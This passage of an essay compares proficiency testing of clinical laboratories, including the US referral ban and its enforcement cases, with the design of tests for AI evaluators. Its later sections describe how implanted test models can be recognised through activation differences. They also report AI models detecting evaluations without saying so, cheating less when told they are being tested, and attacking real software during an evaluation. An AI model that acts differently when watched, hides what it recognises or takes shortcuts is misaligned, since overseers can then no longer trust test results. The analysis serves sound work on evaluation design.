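Forensic scientists have a similar worry. *Blind testing in firearms*, a 2022 report on a blind programme in Houston, cites concerns that proficiency tests are too easy, as well as evidence that examiners may behave differently when they know they are being tested. If both are true, a high score on an open test could overstate an examiner's casework accuracy for two reasons. Disguising the test could prevent the change in behaviour, but it would not make the test harder.

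Peterson and colleagues recommended that organisers of clinical tests make their samples as much like patients' samples as possible. They also wanted small side studies with fresh frozen samples from a single patient. These studies could help show how much of a laboratory's error comes from the artificial material, but they would not measure special handling unless the organiser also disguised some of the samples.

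### A soil study that found almost no gap

Not all studies find that laboratories do worse on blind tests. In a Brazilian programme, 50 commercial soil laboratories analysed 20 open samples over a year and another five blind samples sent in clients' names. They measured acidity, organic matter and several nutrients, giving 8,750 results. Over 93% were satisfactory, and the share of questionable or unsatisfactory results was between 2% and 4% in both the open and the blind tests.

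Perhaps these laboratories treated all their samples alike, or soil analysis is routine enough that extra care makes little difference. But the scoring method could also have hidden a gap between open and blind performance. The programme used z-scores, which measure how far a result lies from the group's average in units of a standard deviation. If that standard deviation comes from the participants' own results, as it appears to have done here, the scores can fail to show a general loss of precision. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 units on open samples and 10 on blind ones. A result that is 10 units off then gets a z-score of 2 in the open test but only 1 in the blind test.

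This happened in the dust and paint trial. When EPA recalculated its limits from the blind results, the extra scatter widened them, so only values that EPA had already flagged as outliers fell outside the new limits.

Individual soil laboratories also often ranked differently on the open and blind tests. Twenty-one ranked in the top class on at least one kind of test, but only 12 did so on both. Fourteen ranked in the bottom class on at least one, and five did so on both. Some laboratories may have taken more care with open samples than others did. The differences could also be noise, since five blind samples are too few to rank a laboratory reliably.

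### Which rival explanations remain

| Comparison | Same material both ways? | Same laboratories both ways? | Main rival to extra care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood lead (Parsons and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Contamination or mix-ups before the sample reached the laboratory |
| Dust and paint (EPA) | Yes, with checks on the transfer of dust wipes | Yes | Clients' mistakes with labels and units |
| Urine drugs (Davis and colleagues) | Similar, but hard to compare | Yes, all volunteers | Different reporting thresholds |
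| Fungi (Reilly and colleagues) | No, only the same species | Partly, 88 of the 188 | Easier cultures in the open test |
| Soil (Brazil) | Unclear | Yes | No clear gap to explain, but the scoring may hide one |

The two studies of lead testing are the most convincing because the main remaining alternative explanation is different in each. Contamination might explain some of the bad blood results, but EPA tested its dust wipes for contamination and found none. Clients' mistakes explain some of EPA's odd results, but the gap remained after EPA corrected the mistakes it found. Extra care explains both results more simply than two unrelated handling faults do, although "care" here has to include the second looks and clerical checks that laboratories give to tests but not to patients' samples.

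These figures are old. The blood lead study came out in 2001, and more recent writers often discuss special handling without measuring it. In 2025, Tkachenko and colleagues still had to rely on anecdotal evidence that some laboratories stop other work to concentrate on test samples. Modern automated instruments may narrow the gap by leaving analysts less room to take extra care during a single run. But they also make it easy to run a test sample two or three times, which could widen the gap.

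### What an open score can still predict

None of this makes open scores worthless. Lawson, Tholen and colleagues (1995), in *The Validity of Proficiency Testing*, compared laboratories' open test results with their internal quality-control records, which come from control samples that a laboratory runs to check its own methods. Laboratories whose glucose results ran high on one tended to run high on the other, with a correlation of 0.79 across 156 laboratories. For potassium, the correlation was a more modest 0.42. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings agreed perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated.)

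Agreement on random error was weaker for three of the four substances. The correlation was 0.33 for glucose, and there was no significant correlation for phosphorus. We would expect roughly this pattern if some laboratories average repeat runs on test samples, since averaging reduces only the random error. But potassium does not fit the pattern, and other differences between the two programmes could have the same effect. Staff can also recognise control samples, so the records do not show how a laboratory treats its patients' samples.

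Lawson and colleagues also found that laboratories that perform poorly tend to keep doing so. Of 5,017 laboratories tested in chemistry from 1992 to 1994, 5.1% were in the lowest group all three years, compared with 0.8% expected by chance. The seven blood lead laboratories would not have stood out in these records, because their scores on open tests were fine.

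## Sending the sample to another laboratory: the ban on referral and its enforcement

A laboratory can improve its chance of passing a proficiency test by reporting a better laboratory's answers, but this does not make its patients' results more accurate. Suppose one laboratory is right 80% of the time and its neighbour 95%. By the earlier formula, the weaker laboratory passes a five-sample event about 74% of the time with its own answers and about 98% of the time with its neighbour's, while 20% of its patients' results are wrong in both cases.

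Copying also spoils the test for other participants, because organisers often set the target from the participants' own answers. Suppose ten laboratories measure glucose in a sample that contains 100 mg/dL. Nine report 100 and one reports 110. The mean is 101, the 8% tolerance puts the upper limit at about 109, and the high laboratory fails. If three of the others copy the high laboratory instead, the mean rises to 104, the limit rises to about 112, and all four pass, and the organiser cannot tell that only one of them measured 110.

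### What the law forbids

The Code of Federal Regulations broadly bans both comparing answers and referring samples. Even separate sites of one organisation may not discuss their results before the deadline, and a laboratory may not send out any part of a test sample for an analysis that it is certified to do itself.

A laboratory that receives another laboratory's proficiency test sample must report it to the regulator, whatever the reason for sending it. Under CMS guidance, the receiving laboratory should name the sender and the tests it requested, and should not run those tests. Much of the enforcement depends on these reports, because the sender has little reason to report itself and the organiser sees only the submitted answers.

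The ban covered a lot of routine work, because many laboratories do only part of a test themselves. A small laboratory may screen blood for HIV and send every positive sample to a second laboratory, which confirms the result by another method. Some abnormal results automatically trigger a follow-up test ("reflex testing"), and sometimes two laboratories each measure one component of a single result ("distributive testing"). Sending a patient's sample to another laboratory for these purposes is good practice, but sending a proficiency sample is referral, so a technician who obeyed the instruction to treat test samples like patients' samples could break the law.

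When CMS wrote the rules in 1992, some commenters asked it to let laboratories refer proficiency test samples whenever they would refer a patient's sample. CMS refused because it wanted to assess each laboratory's own service, not the combined service of two. It also expected to rely on other laboratories to report suspicious requests, and they would not know which requests to report if some referrals were legal. Laboratories must therefore stop at the point where they would send a patient's sample out, and mark the results form "Would refer" or "Test not performed".

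### Checking answers and copying them

Wade Pediatrics failed parts of two proficiency tests in 2005. A CMS investigator suggested that it get training from another certified laboratory and compare equipment with it, and Wade arranged both with the nearby Muskogee Regional Medical Center. When the next test samples came in February 2006, a technician took them to Muskogee, ran them on Muskogee's equipment, then brought them back and ran them again at Wade. In May, Wade again checked its answers against Muskogee's before submitting them. CMS revoked Wade's certificate for a year.

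Wade argued that it had only double-checked its work and had not passed off Muskogee's results as its own. Gorsuch (2009), writing for a federal appeals court in *Wade Pediatrics v. Department of Health and Human Services*, rejected this argument and compared Wade to a student who looks over a classmate's shoulder during an exam to check an answer. Laboratories may be free to consult each other before or after a test, but not during it.

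The statistics support the comparison. In the earlier example, 79% of the laboratory's single runs are acceptable. If it knew an accurate neighbouring laboratory's answer and repeated a run once whenever its own result looked wrong, it would end up with an acceptable answer about 96% of the time ($1 - 0.21^2$). Every number it submitted would still be a real measurement from its own instrument. It could not do this for patients, because nobody would give it an answer to compare with.

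Wade also said it had acted on the investigator's advice. The court found no sign that CMS had ever told Wade to share test samples, and it distinguished training and equipment checks from comparing answers during a test.

A laboratory in Puerto Rico went further than Wade. According to the Departmental Appeals Board's *Laboratorio Concordia Lugaro* (2021), its director told an inspector that from 2018 it had sent samples for certain tests to a second laboratory, which she also directed, and reported that laboratory's results as its own. She later admitted to only one referral, and said an official had allowed it because Hurricane Maria had cut off the electricity. The judge did not believe her. The laboratory had no records of doing the tests, and it had reported results for October 2018 even though the organiser had withheld the samples over an unpaid bill. It lost its certificate and had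 to pay $2,000 for each of eight violations.

### What "intentional" meant

Until 2012, the statute said that any laboratory that "intentionally refers" its test samples to another laboratory for analysis "shall" lose its certificate for at least a year. Its owner and operator could not own or run any certified laboratory for two years. The laboratory also lost its payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. The pathologist Anthony Killeen, in CAP Today's *Hard line may soften in PT referral cases*, explains that judges took "intentionally" to mean only that someone had meant to send the sample.

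Victor Valley Community Hospital in California lost its certificate under this reading. In 2007 its laboratory could not complete the identification of two bacterial samples. A technician then sent them to Quest, a large commercial laboratory, clearly labeled as proficiency samples and with a form asking for further tests. Quest telephoned CMS four days later. It never tested the samples, and Victor Valley submitted only its own results.

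The hospital argued that it had hidden nothing and had treated the samples as it would a patient's. The Departmental Appeals Board, the government's internal appeals body, upheld the revocation in *Victor Valley Community Hospital/Clinical Laboratory and Tomasz Pawlowski, M.D.* (2010). The label counted against the hospital because it proved that the technician knew what she was sending. The Board also held that the same-manner rule governs only what a laboratory does on its own premises, so the rule does not conflict with the ban.

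Nobody established why the technician sent the samples. She did not testify. The hospital's lawyers said she had thought she should treat the samples like a patient's, but they also said the hospital had a policy against sending them out. The form for Quest listed repeats of Victor Valley's own tests as well as new ones, so she may have wanted a second opinion on the hospital's answers. The Board did not need to determine her motive because it made no difference to the ruling.

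The word still excluded some cases. In the Departmental Appeals Board's *J.B. and Greeta B. Arthur Comprehensive Cancer Center Laboratory* (2011), a judge considered a Missouri cancer clinic that stored its leftover test samples in a sister laboratory's refrigerator. The sister laboratory tested them, and its technician said it had done so on its own initiative. She also typed the clinic's results into the organiser's website, but said she had not compared them with her own laboratory's. The judge accepted that the clinic had sent the samples for storage, not analysis, and overturned the penalty. The decision rested largely on the accounts of the staff involved, and the technician could easily have compared the results if she had wanted to.

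### The Ohio State case

In February 2012, the laboratory at Ohio State University's medical center sent a proficiency sample to Mayo Medical Laboratories by mistake. Some of its staff had recognised the sample and said it should stay in the building. Mayo telephoned the next day to say it had not run the tests and would report the referral. Ohio State also reported itself, then looked through two years of blood-culture samples and found others that had gone to a sister hospital, bringing the total to six since 2009.

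The Dark Report's *CLIA Proficiency Testing Makes News Headlines* (2012), a trade newsletter issue devoted to the case, reports that the laboratory handled about 9,200 proficiency tests a year. Six referrals would be a tiny share of that, although the search covered only blood cultures. In June 2012, CMS announced that it would revoke the laboratory's certificate and that the violations put patients in "immediate jeopardy". CMS told the newsletter that a referral was intentional if any employee knew that a proficiency sample had been sent to another laboratory for testing. CMS made no allowance for laboratories that reported themselves, because the law contained none.

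Ohio State settled in January 2013. It kept its certificate, paid $268,000, retrained its staff and appointed a new medical director, according to Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2013). It had also spent $450,550 on lawyers, as G2 Intelligence's *OSU Spends More Than $700,000 to Keep Lab Open* (2015) reports.

### The 2012 law and the three grades of sanction

By then Congress had changed the law. The Taking Essential Steps for Testing Act (TEST Act) of December 2012 replaced "shall" with "may", as CDC's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* (2013) shows by marking the changes in the statute's text. CMS no longer had to revoke the certificate, and it could impose lighter sanctions in place of the two-year ban on the owner. In May 2014, CMS published a rule that set out three grades:

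| What the laboratory did | What CMS does |
|---|---|
| Reported another laboratory's results as its own, or made a second referral within the period covering its last two inspection cycles | Revokes the certificate for at least a year, bars the owner and operator for at least a year, and may add a fine |
| Obtained another laboratory's results before the deadline, but did not report them as its own | Suspends or limits the certificate for less than a year, with a fine and compulsory staff training |
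| Sent samples out, but got no results back before the deadline | Imposes a fine and compulsory staff training |

The lowest grade covers accidents. *PT referral rules bring regulatory relief for labs* (Fiegl, 2014) describes one in which a courier picks up test samples along with patients' samples, and the laboratory notices and has the test samples destroyed before anyone tests them. Fiegl also reports CMS's estimate that about six cases a year would qualify for lighter sanctions, which would cost an average of $150,000 each. Revocation had cost laboratories an average of $578,000.

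A second rule that month dealt with automatic follow-up testing. If a laboratory refers a test sample only for reflex, confirmatory or distributive testing, and its written procedures would have sent a patient's sample the same way, CMS treats the referral as improper but not intentional. Dyer (2014), in *CLIA Update*, calls this a "one-time, narrow exception". The exception can have odd results. A laboratory whose procedures send every HIV-positive sample for confirmation may qualify if it refers both positive samples in a test. But if it refers the first, then remembers the ban and keeps the second, it has departed from its procedures and could lose its certificate.

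Under these grades, a first offence like Victor Valley's would probably bring a fine and training. Ohio State might be treated no better than before, even though Fiegl says outrage over an Ohio case helped prompt the TEST Act. The definition of a repeat referral covers a second instance "for any reason", so a laboratory that finds six old mistakes and reports them all would seem to fall into the top grade. CLN, a laboratory medicine magazine, reported that hospital and laboratory groups told CMS its proposed sanctions were still too severe.

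### Strictness and honest error

Regulators can rarely prove why a laboratory sent a sample out. Wade said it was trying to improve, and the director in Puerto Rico said she had permission. If a good motive were a defence, every laboratory that got caught would claim one, and an inspector would have to disprove it years later from incomplete records. Under a flat ban, regulators need only prove that the laboratory knowingly sent the sample out. The ban also gives receiving laboratories such as Quest and Mayo a simple instruction to follow, and both did report the referrals.

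The judge in the Puerto Rico case added that even an honest referral can do harm, because it can hide poor work that endangers patients. This is true if the referring laboratory gets a result back. It is much less true of Victor Valley or of the sample that Ohio State sent to Mayo, because the receiving laboratories never ran the tests and the scores still reflected the referring laboratories' own work.

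The critics' strongest argument was about self-reporting. Jack Bierig, a lawyer who had handled similar cases, asked in The Dark Report why any laboratory would report an accidental referral if it would face the same penalty as a cheat. Ohio State would have reason to regret searching its old records. A regulator that depends on others to report violations shouldn't discourage laboratories from looking for their own, and the 2014 penalty grades still don't explicitly reward those that do.

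The ban also makes it harder to hide the proficiency test from staff. An experienced laboratory director, unnamed in the newsletter, said that bench staff should ideally not know which sample is the test. But somebody has to know, or the laboratory will send the sample out as it would a patient's. The director solved this by giving the sample an ordinary label and having a compliance officer watch the refrigerators and the send-out area. This can work in a large laboratory, but in a small one the compliance officer may also run the tests, and would then know which sample is the proficiency test.

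The strict reading seems right for laboratories that obtain another laboratory's answers before the deadline, whatever their motives. Compulsory revocation was too harsh for laboratories that did not obtain them. A laboratory that finds and reports its own mistakes should get a lighter penalty than one that waits for somebody else to report them.

### What would count as referral for an AI evaluator

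Nobody appears to have proposed a referral rule for AI evaluators, so this analysis is an inference from the clinical cases. Evaluators routinely share much more of their work than clinical laboratories do. They use each other's software, run joint tests, hire specialists and ask developers why a model is behaving strangely. A rule that banned all outside help would test evaluators under conditions they never work in.

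CMS tests each laboratory alone because it certifies laboratories individually. A foreign government would rely on an evaluator's finished assessment and care less about who did which part, so it makes sense to test the combination of staff, contractors and tools that normally produces an assessment. The test should allow outside help if the evaluator would have the same help with a real model, and if the helper is neither another participant nor someone who already knows the answer.

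An evaluator should be allowed to run another institute's published test software, just as a hospital may buy the same analyser as another hospital. Sending the test model to that institute so that its staff can run the software is referral. Likewise, an evaluator may run its own copy of another institute's investigator agent, but should not use a version that the other institute operates if that institute can read the findings.

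If an evaluator always hires the same biologists to probe models for dangerous knowledge, banning them from the test would make the evaluator look worse than it is. Hiring contractors only for the test, however, would be special handling. Evaluators could register their regular contractors before the round begins and say how much of the work they usually do. The organiser would also need to know whether any contractor works for several participants. If five evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing an implanted behaviour, and their errors are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 tests. If all five give that work to the same contractor, they could all miss it one time in five.

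In the International Network's first joint exercise, the institutes found a software fault by comparing notes. Such exercises are worth holding, but between rounds of proficiency tests, because comparing notes during a round would let an institute with a fault correct its score, as Wade could with Muskogee's results. After the deadline, participants should talk freely so that an evaluator can learn why it missed something that others found.

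**Developers.** An evaluator working with a real model may need to ask the developer whether its copy is faulty or how to run it. In a test, the organiser can take the developer's place and answer such questions from a script, so that every participant gets the same information. But test models will often be modified versions of existing ones, and the original model's developer can compare strange outputs with those of the unmodified model. Asking that developer whether the outputs are normal is therefore close to asking for the answer. Such questions should go through the organiser.

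The clinical system for catching referrals would not work well for AI evaluators. Quest and Mayo could see a labelled vial, but one AI evaluator could help another just by passing on the phrase that triggers an implanted behaviour, and nobody else would see a sample move. A duty to report such messages would still be worth having, but two allied governments might both prefer not to report them.

The organiser could make copying less useful by giving participants different versions of the test model. Suppose eight evaluators share four versions, two evaluators to each, and every version has its own trigger phrase. An evaluator that copies the phrase of another participant chosen at random has only a one in seven chance of getting the right one. If an evaluator reports a phrase found only in another participant's version, the organiser would also have strong reason to suspect copying. One drawback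 is that some versions may be harder than others, which makes scores harder to compare. Another is that a general hint such as "look for trigger phrases" would help with every version.

A workable rule might read as follows:

1. From the day the test models arrive until the deadline, participants do not discuss the models, their methods for examining them or their findings with one another, and do not give one another access to the models.
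2. A participant may use any tool or contractor that it registered before the round and uses in the same way on real models.
3. Questions that would normally go to a developer go to the organiser.
4. Anyone who receives a test model, or information about one, from a participant reports it to the organiser and does not examine the model.
5. If a participant reports its own breach before anyone else does, the organiser cancels the affected result and offers a new test model. If a participant submits another's findings as its own, it fails the round, and the organiser tells the other governments why.

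The fifth clause is milder than US law because an organiser could only withdraw its endorsement of a national evaluator, not shut it down. If it did, the other governments would have to decide whether to accept that evaluator's assessments anyway or insist on re-running them.

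## How an AI evaluator could recognise a test model

The referral rule only works if participants know which models are tests. Otherwise, an evaluator might question the developer about a test model or show it to another institute. In an open test, participants are told which models are tests, but an organiser who wanted to prevent special handling might present a test model as an ordinary one. The evaluator could still recognise the test from how the model arrived, from the model itself, or from an AI agent that noticed something artificial while probing it. Some of these clues also matter in open tests because they can reveal the answer.

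### How the model arrives

A national evaluator works closely with the developers whose models it assesses. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which covers the institute's first year, UK AISI asks for regular technical discussions with the developer's own testers and for the results of their internal tests. It also asks for both the version of each model that the public will get and a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests.

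A test model has no launch date and no engineers who have spent months on it. The organiser could hire people to play the engineers, but they would have to answer detailed questions about a training run that never happened. The organiser would also need to implant the same behaviour in both versions of the model, because a missing version would look odd.

The terms of access could also be a clue. A table by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, lists the access developers have given outside evaluators. OpenAI gave them early versions of GPT-5 as well as the final candidates, for up to three weeks at a time. Google DeepMind allowed up to five weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro but capped the number of queries. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet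 4.5. It also finds that evaluators can often only send a model questions and read its answers ("black-box" access), without seeing its internal workings.

Developers may also want a say over what the evaluator publishes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, although it redacted nothing. An evaluator used to such terms would be suspicious of a model that came with its full weights (the numbers that define it), two months to study them and no confidentiality agreement. The organiser has fewer trade secrets to protect than a developer, so it would have to impose restrictions it doesn't need to make the test look real, and these could make the evaluator's job harder.

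The test model's abilities may also not match its cover story. UK AISI has focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. An organiser without a leading developer's help would probably have to modify a public model. If that model were old or small, the evaluator would recognise it as a test model from its scores on the first day of testing.

An evaluator could recognise a test model by combining clues that are inconclusive on their own. Suppose that an evaluator receives 20 models a year, four of them tests, and that developer contacts are missing for half of the test models and one in 20 of the real ones. On average, two test models and 0.8 real ones will lack a contact, so a model without one has a 71% chance of being a test. If a second clue is equally informative and independent of the first, a model with both has a 96% chance. In practice, the second clue would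 often add less because the clues would occur together. For example, an organiser with no developer behind it will lack both a contact and a launch date.

UK AISI gives each main developer and each pre-release exercise a code name, and limits information to staff who need it. A test organiser could use these practices to hide a test model's origin from some staff, though the people who negotiate access would be hard to fool.

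### Matching the model to a public one

If the evaluator has the test model's weights, it can compare them with those of public models. Further training on a narrow subject usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so the original should stand out as a very close match. With black-box access, the evaluator can ask the test model and a public model the same questions and look for shared mistakes and phrasing. UK AISI periodically runs its tests on public systems to get baseline scores, so it would already have some results to compare.

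A match does not prove that the model is a test, because many companies build products by modifying public models. A match would be stronger evidence if the model supposedly came from a developer that trains its own models from scratch.

### Traces of the training

Once the evaluator has found the original model, it may be able to work out what the organiser changed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied models that researchers had given unusual properties by training them on a narrow subject. These models resemble the test models an organiser might make.

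A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. If $h^{\text{original}}$ is the list at a certain layer and token before the narrow training, and $h^{\text{trained}}$ is the list at the same place afterwards, the activation difference is

$$\delta = h^{\text{trained}} - h^{\text{original}}.$$

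Minder and colleagues ran both versions of each model on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text unrelated to the narrow training. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the differences between the versions at the middle layer over all the samples. The averages still contained information about the training subject.

They read the averages in two ways. First, they inserted the average difference into the model while it processed a meaningless prompt, and looked at which words it then gave a high probability. Second, they added a scaled-up copy of the difference to the model's activations while it answered an everyday question. Training on sequences of numbers had given one of the models a preference for cats. For this model, the first method produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With the second, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by offering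 a "cozy cat coffee".

The study covered 33 models, trained from seven original models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, such as wrong advice on baking cakes, from invented documents. Six had trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, six had trained on a guessing game in which they had to hide a secret word, and the last was the cat model.

To measure how much the differences revealed, Minder and colleagues gave them to an investigator agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to describe the training. The agent could also ask both versions of the model up to five questions. For comparison, other agents worked without the differences and could ask up to 50 questions. A second AI model, given the right answers, graded the descriptions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually meant the agent had identified the broad subject, and higher grades required specific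 details.

| | Differences, no questions | Differences, 5 questions | No differences, 50 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with a grade of at least 2 | 82% | 91% | 39% |
| Models with a grade of at least 4 | 24% | 30% | 1% |

An agent with the differences therefore did far better than one with ten times as many questions. The advantage varied with the kind of model. Agents without the differences did very well on the guessing-game models, which talked openly about their game.

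The traces probably arise because all the training examples share a subject, so a model can predict them slightly better by always favouring that subject. Minder and colleagues checked this by finding the average difference between the trained and original models' activations, then replacing the trained model's activations along that direction with the original's. This made three models they tested worse at predicting their training documents. It also made two of the three better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that favouring the subject had made their predictions of other text worse.

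An evaluator may not need the exact version that the organiser started from. Developers often release a raw "base" model alongside a version trained to hold conversations. In a smaller experiment on models with false facts, the agent did about as well when it compared the trained chat model with the base model, even though the conversational training had added many other differences. That broad training left little or no readable trace. Training on a moderately specialised field did leave a trace, though a weaker one, so an evaluator that treated every trace as a sign of a test would sometimes mistake a genuine specialist model for a test model.

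### Mixing in unrelated data

An organiser can weaken the trace by mixing ordinary text into the training data. Minder and colleagues tried this on three small models, each trained on 40,000 documents containing false facts. Adding 4,000 samples of web text reduced the trace considerably. With 40,000 samples, no agent averaged more than grade 2. With 80,000, adding the difference to the model's activations barely changed the subject of its answers.

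The extra text may also make the model learn the false facts less well. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount of extra text was enough to remove the trace, but it also weakened the learning of the false facts. This loss was much smaller in the other two models. An organiser would need to check every test model after training, because an evaluator that reported nothing might be right if the behaviour had become too weak to matter. Removing this trace also doesn't show that the model has no others, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge.

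### When recognising the test gives away the answer

Clinical staff can recognise a test vial from its label without learning anything about the glucose inside. Activation differences, however, may show an evaluator both that the model is a test and what the organiser put into it. If the differences yield only words about risky investments, the evaluator knows to investigate that topic. This would help even in an open test, where the evaluator already knows the model is a test.

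Knowing the subject alone may not be enough to pass. Even with the differences and five questions, the agent reached grade 4 for only 30% of the models. None of the four groups included models that behave normally until a certain phrase appears, so the study does not show whether the method could recover a hidden trigger. But an evaluator that knew the subject could focus its remaining effort on it, and a human team might get further than the agent did.

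The method requires the activations of both models, so an organiser could block it by offering only black-box access. That would also stop evaluators from using other internal methods that work well on real models. If the organiser allows internal access, an evaluator can use activation differences without breaking the proposed referral rule, provided it uses them the same way on real models. Its score would still be hard to interpret if the method works mainly on narrowly trained test models.

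### What an investigator agent might notice

Evaluators already use AI systems to help probe models. UK AISI, for instance, has built a testing tool on Petri, an open-source program in which one AI model questions another. An AI evaluator might recognise a test model that human evaluators took to be real, especially if the AI's training data included descriptions of similar models.

There appear to be no measurements of how often this happens. The available figures are for models being tested, so applying them to agents that do the testing is an inference. They do show that recent models often consider whether they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation.

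Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, suggests that models become suspicious partly because a test is publicly known. Meta searched the written reasoning of its Muse Spark model for any sign that the model suspected a test of its behaviour. Such signs appeared at an average rate of 17.6% on public benchmarks but only 1.0% on internal tests that Meta had not discussed publicly. The name of Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, appeared in some of the reasoning.

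Meta offers two explanations for the gap. The model may have encountered descriptions of the public benchmarks during training, or the internal tests may have seemed more realistic. If the first is right, an organiser would have reason to avoid implanted behaviours that researchers have already written about, because an agent that had encountered Minder and colleagues' study might immediately recognise a model with strange views on cakes. If the second is right, the organiser would have reason to choose behaviours that could plausibly arise in a real model.

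However, an investigator agent doesn't see the same evidence as a model under test. Test designers often place the model in a contrived situation, such as an invitation to cheat, and the model may notice. The agent has the ordinary task of examining another model, and only that model's behaviour may look artificial, which could make a test model harder to recognise. But the agent can ask as many questions as its budget allows, while a model under test has to judge from what its testers show it.

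### How recognition could change an agent's work

Some models behave better when they are told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt models into cheating. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work "very tentative", and the comparison used only one environment. If investigator agents react in the same way, they would take fewer shortcuts on a model they recognised as a test than on a real one.

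Meta found weaker signs of such an effect. In only three of 20 evaluations did Muse Spark's results differ significantly between runs in which it voiced suspicion and runs in which it did not. One of the three contained questions that were unanswerable from the information given. Muse Spark correctly declined to answer more than 80% of the time when it voiced suspicion, and less than 60% when it did not. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, because the questions that looked most like tests may also have been the easiest to decline.

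Anthropic reported that awareness of a test shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse.

An agent may also think it is in a test when it is not. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a UK AISI evaluation. In simulated repeats of the incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. An investigator agent that made this mistake could find dangerous behaviour in a real model and treat it as part of an exercise.

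The evaluator's staff might never learn what the agent had recognised. Meta warns that its figures are only a lower bound, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. An evaluator's director who had to sign an attestation like the clinical one could therefore sign in good faith and be wrong, because the agent might have been more thorough with the test model without telling anyone.

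### Special handling by an AI evaluator

The human staff could also change their behaviour, most simply by spending more time. UK AISI describes three levels of testing. Automated tests take a few days, and standard tests, which add manual work, take one or two weeks. The most intensive tests, with teams of specialists, can take several weeks. The institute normally moves to a higher level only when the lower one finds something concerning or surprising. An evaluator that recognised a test model could go straight to the top level.

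Extra attempts can help an AI evaluator even more than repeat runs help a laboratory. Suppose each run of an investigator agent has an independent 5% chance of finding an implanted behaviour. The chance that at least one of $n$ runs finds it is $1 - 0.95^n$, which is 40% for 10 runs and 95% for 60. An evaluator that used 60 runs on test models and 10 on real ones would pass most tests but miss most behaviours of the same kind in real models. More runs would not help if the agent's method could never find the behaviour.

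Evaluators also vary how hard they try to draw out a model's abilities. They can rewrite the prompts, give the model tools, look for ways around its refusals or train it further on the task. UK AISI says a key question when time is short is how much of this to do for each model. Special handling is harder to define here than in a laboratory, where an inspector can count the runs, because an evaluator could always argue that a particular test model needed the extra work.

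An evaluator that recognises a test could also report weaker evidence than it otherwise would. Suppose it gives every model a suspicion score. The scores average 0 for clean models and 2 for models with an implanted behaviour, and both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Reports a finding if the score is above | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2% |
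| 1 | 16% | 16% |

If half the test models are clean controls, lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 raises the share of correct answers from about 74% to 84%. The lower threshold may still be a bad choice for real models. If only one in a hundred has such a behaviour, the evaluator would raise about 16 false alarms per hundred models examined, and each could start a dispute with a developer. The evaluator would therefore have good reason to use the higher threshold on real models, but a government that saw a 16% miss rate in the test would not know that the rate for real models was 50%.

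Clean controls would catch an evaluator that reported everything, but might miss one that lowered its reporting threshold by a sensible amount. Fixing the threshold before the model arrives would be a better safeguard. UK AISI writes and approves its methods, scoring rules and draft reports in advance, but leaves the final prompts and tool settings open because staff have to adapt them to each model. An evaluator that did the same could not easily change its threshold for a test, but it could still spend three weeks adjusting its prompts for a test model and only three days for a real one.

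Some of this extra effort would leave records. The organiser could ask for the staff hours, query counts and computing costs for the test model and compare them with those for the evaluator's recent real assessments, as a laboratory inspector compares printouts. The organiser would need to allow for real differences between the models. Rival governments may also not want to disclose how much work they put into assessing their own models.

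## When evaluation methods fit the test models better than real ones

An evaluator could give every model the same staff, hours and tools and still find more in test models than in real ones, because its methods have come to suit the way organisers make test models. This is teaching to the test, which means getting better at a test's items, or at that type of item, without improving equally at the work the test represents.

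An evaluator can fit its methods to test models without knowing which models are tests. Suppose an institute has ten ways of probing a model. After each round of tests, it learns which implanted behaviours it missed, keeps the three methods that found the most, and uses only those three on every model from then on. If those methods worked because of something that test models share and real models lack, the institute's test scores will rise while its work on real models stays the same or gets worse. Because it uses the same methods on every model, disguising the test models would not prevent the problem, nor would comparing the staff hours spent on test and real models reveal it.

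*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gives an example from a neighbouring field. AI agents searched for training methods that would make small models behave more safely, and kept whichever method scored best on one benchmark. The winning method did not carry over to the other benchmarks, which the agents had not used in the search. Selecting methods by score was enough to cause this failure, without any intention to cheat.

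### Announcing the test items or keeping them secret

Keeping the test's contents secret is the obvious remedy, but it can also reduce how much participants learn. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) explains why by comparing exams to speed checks. If the police announce where they are, drivers slow down only there. If the police hide, drivers slow down everywhere or nowhere, depending on whether the risk of a fine outweighs the time saved by speeding.

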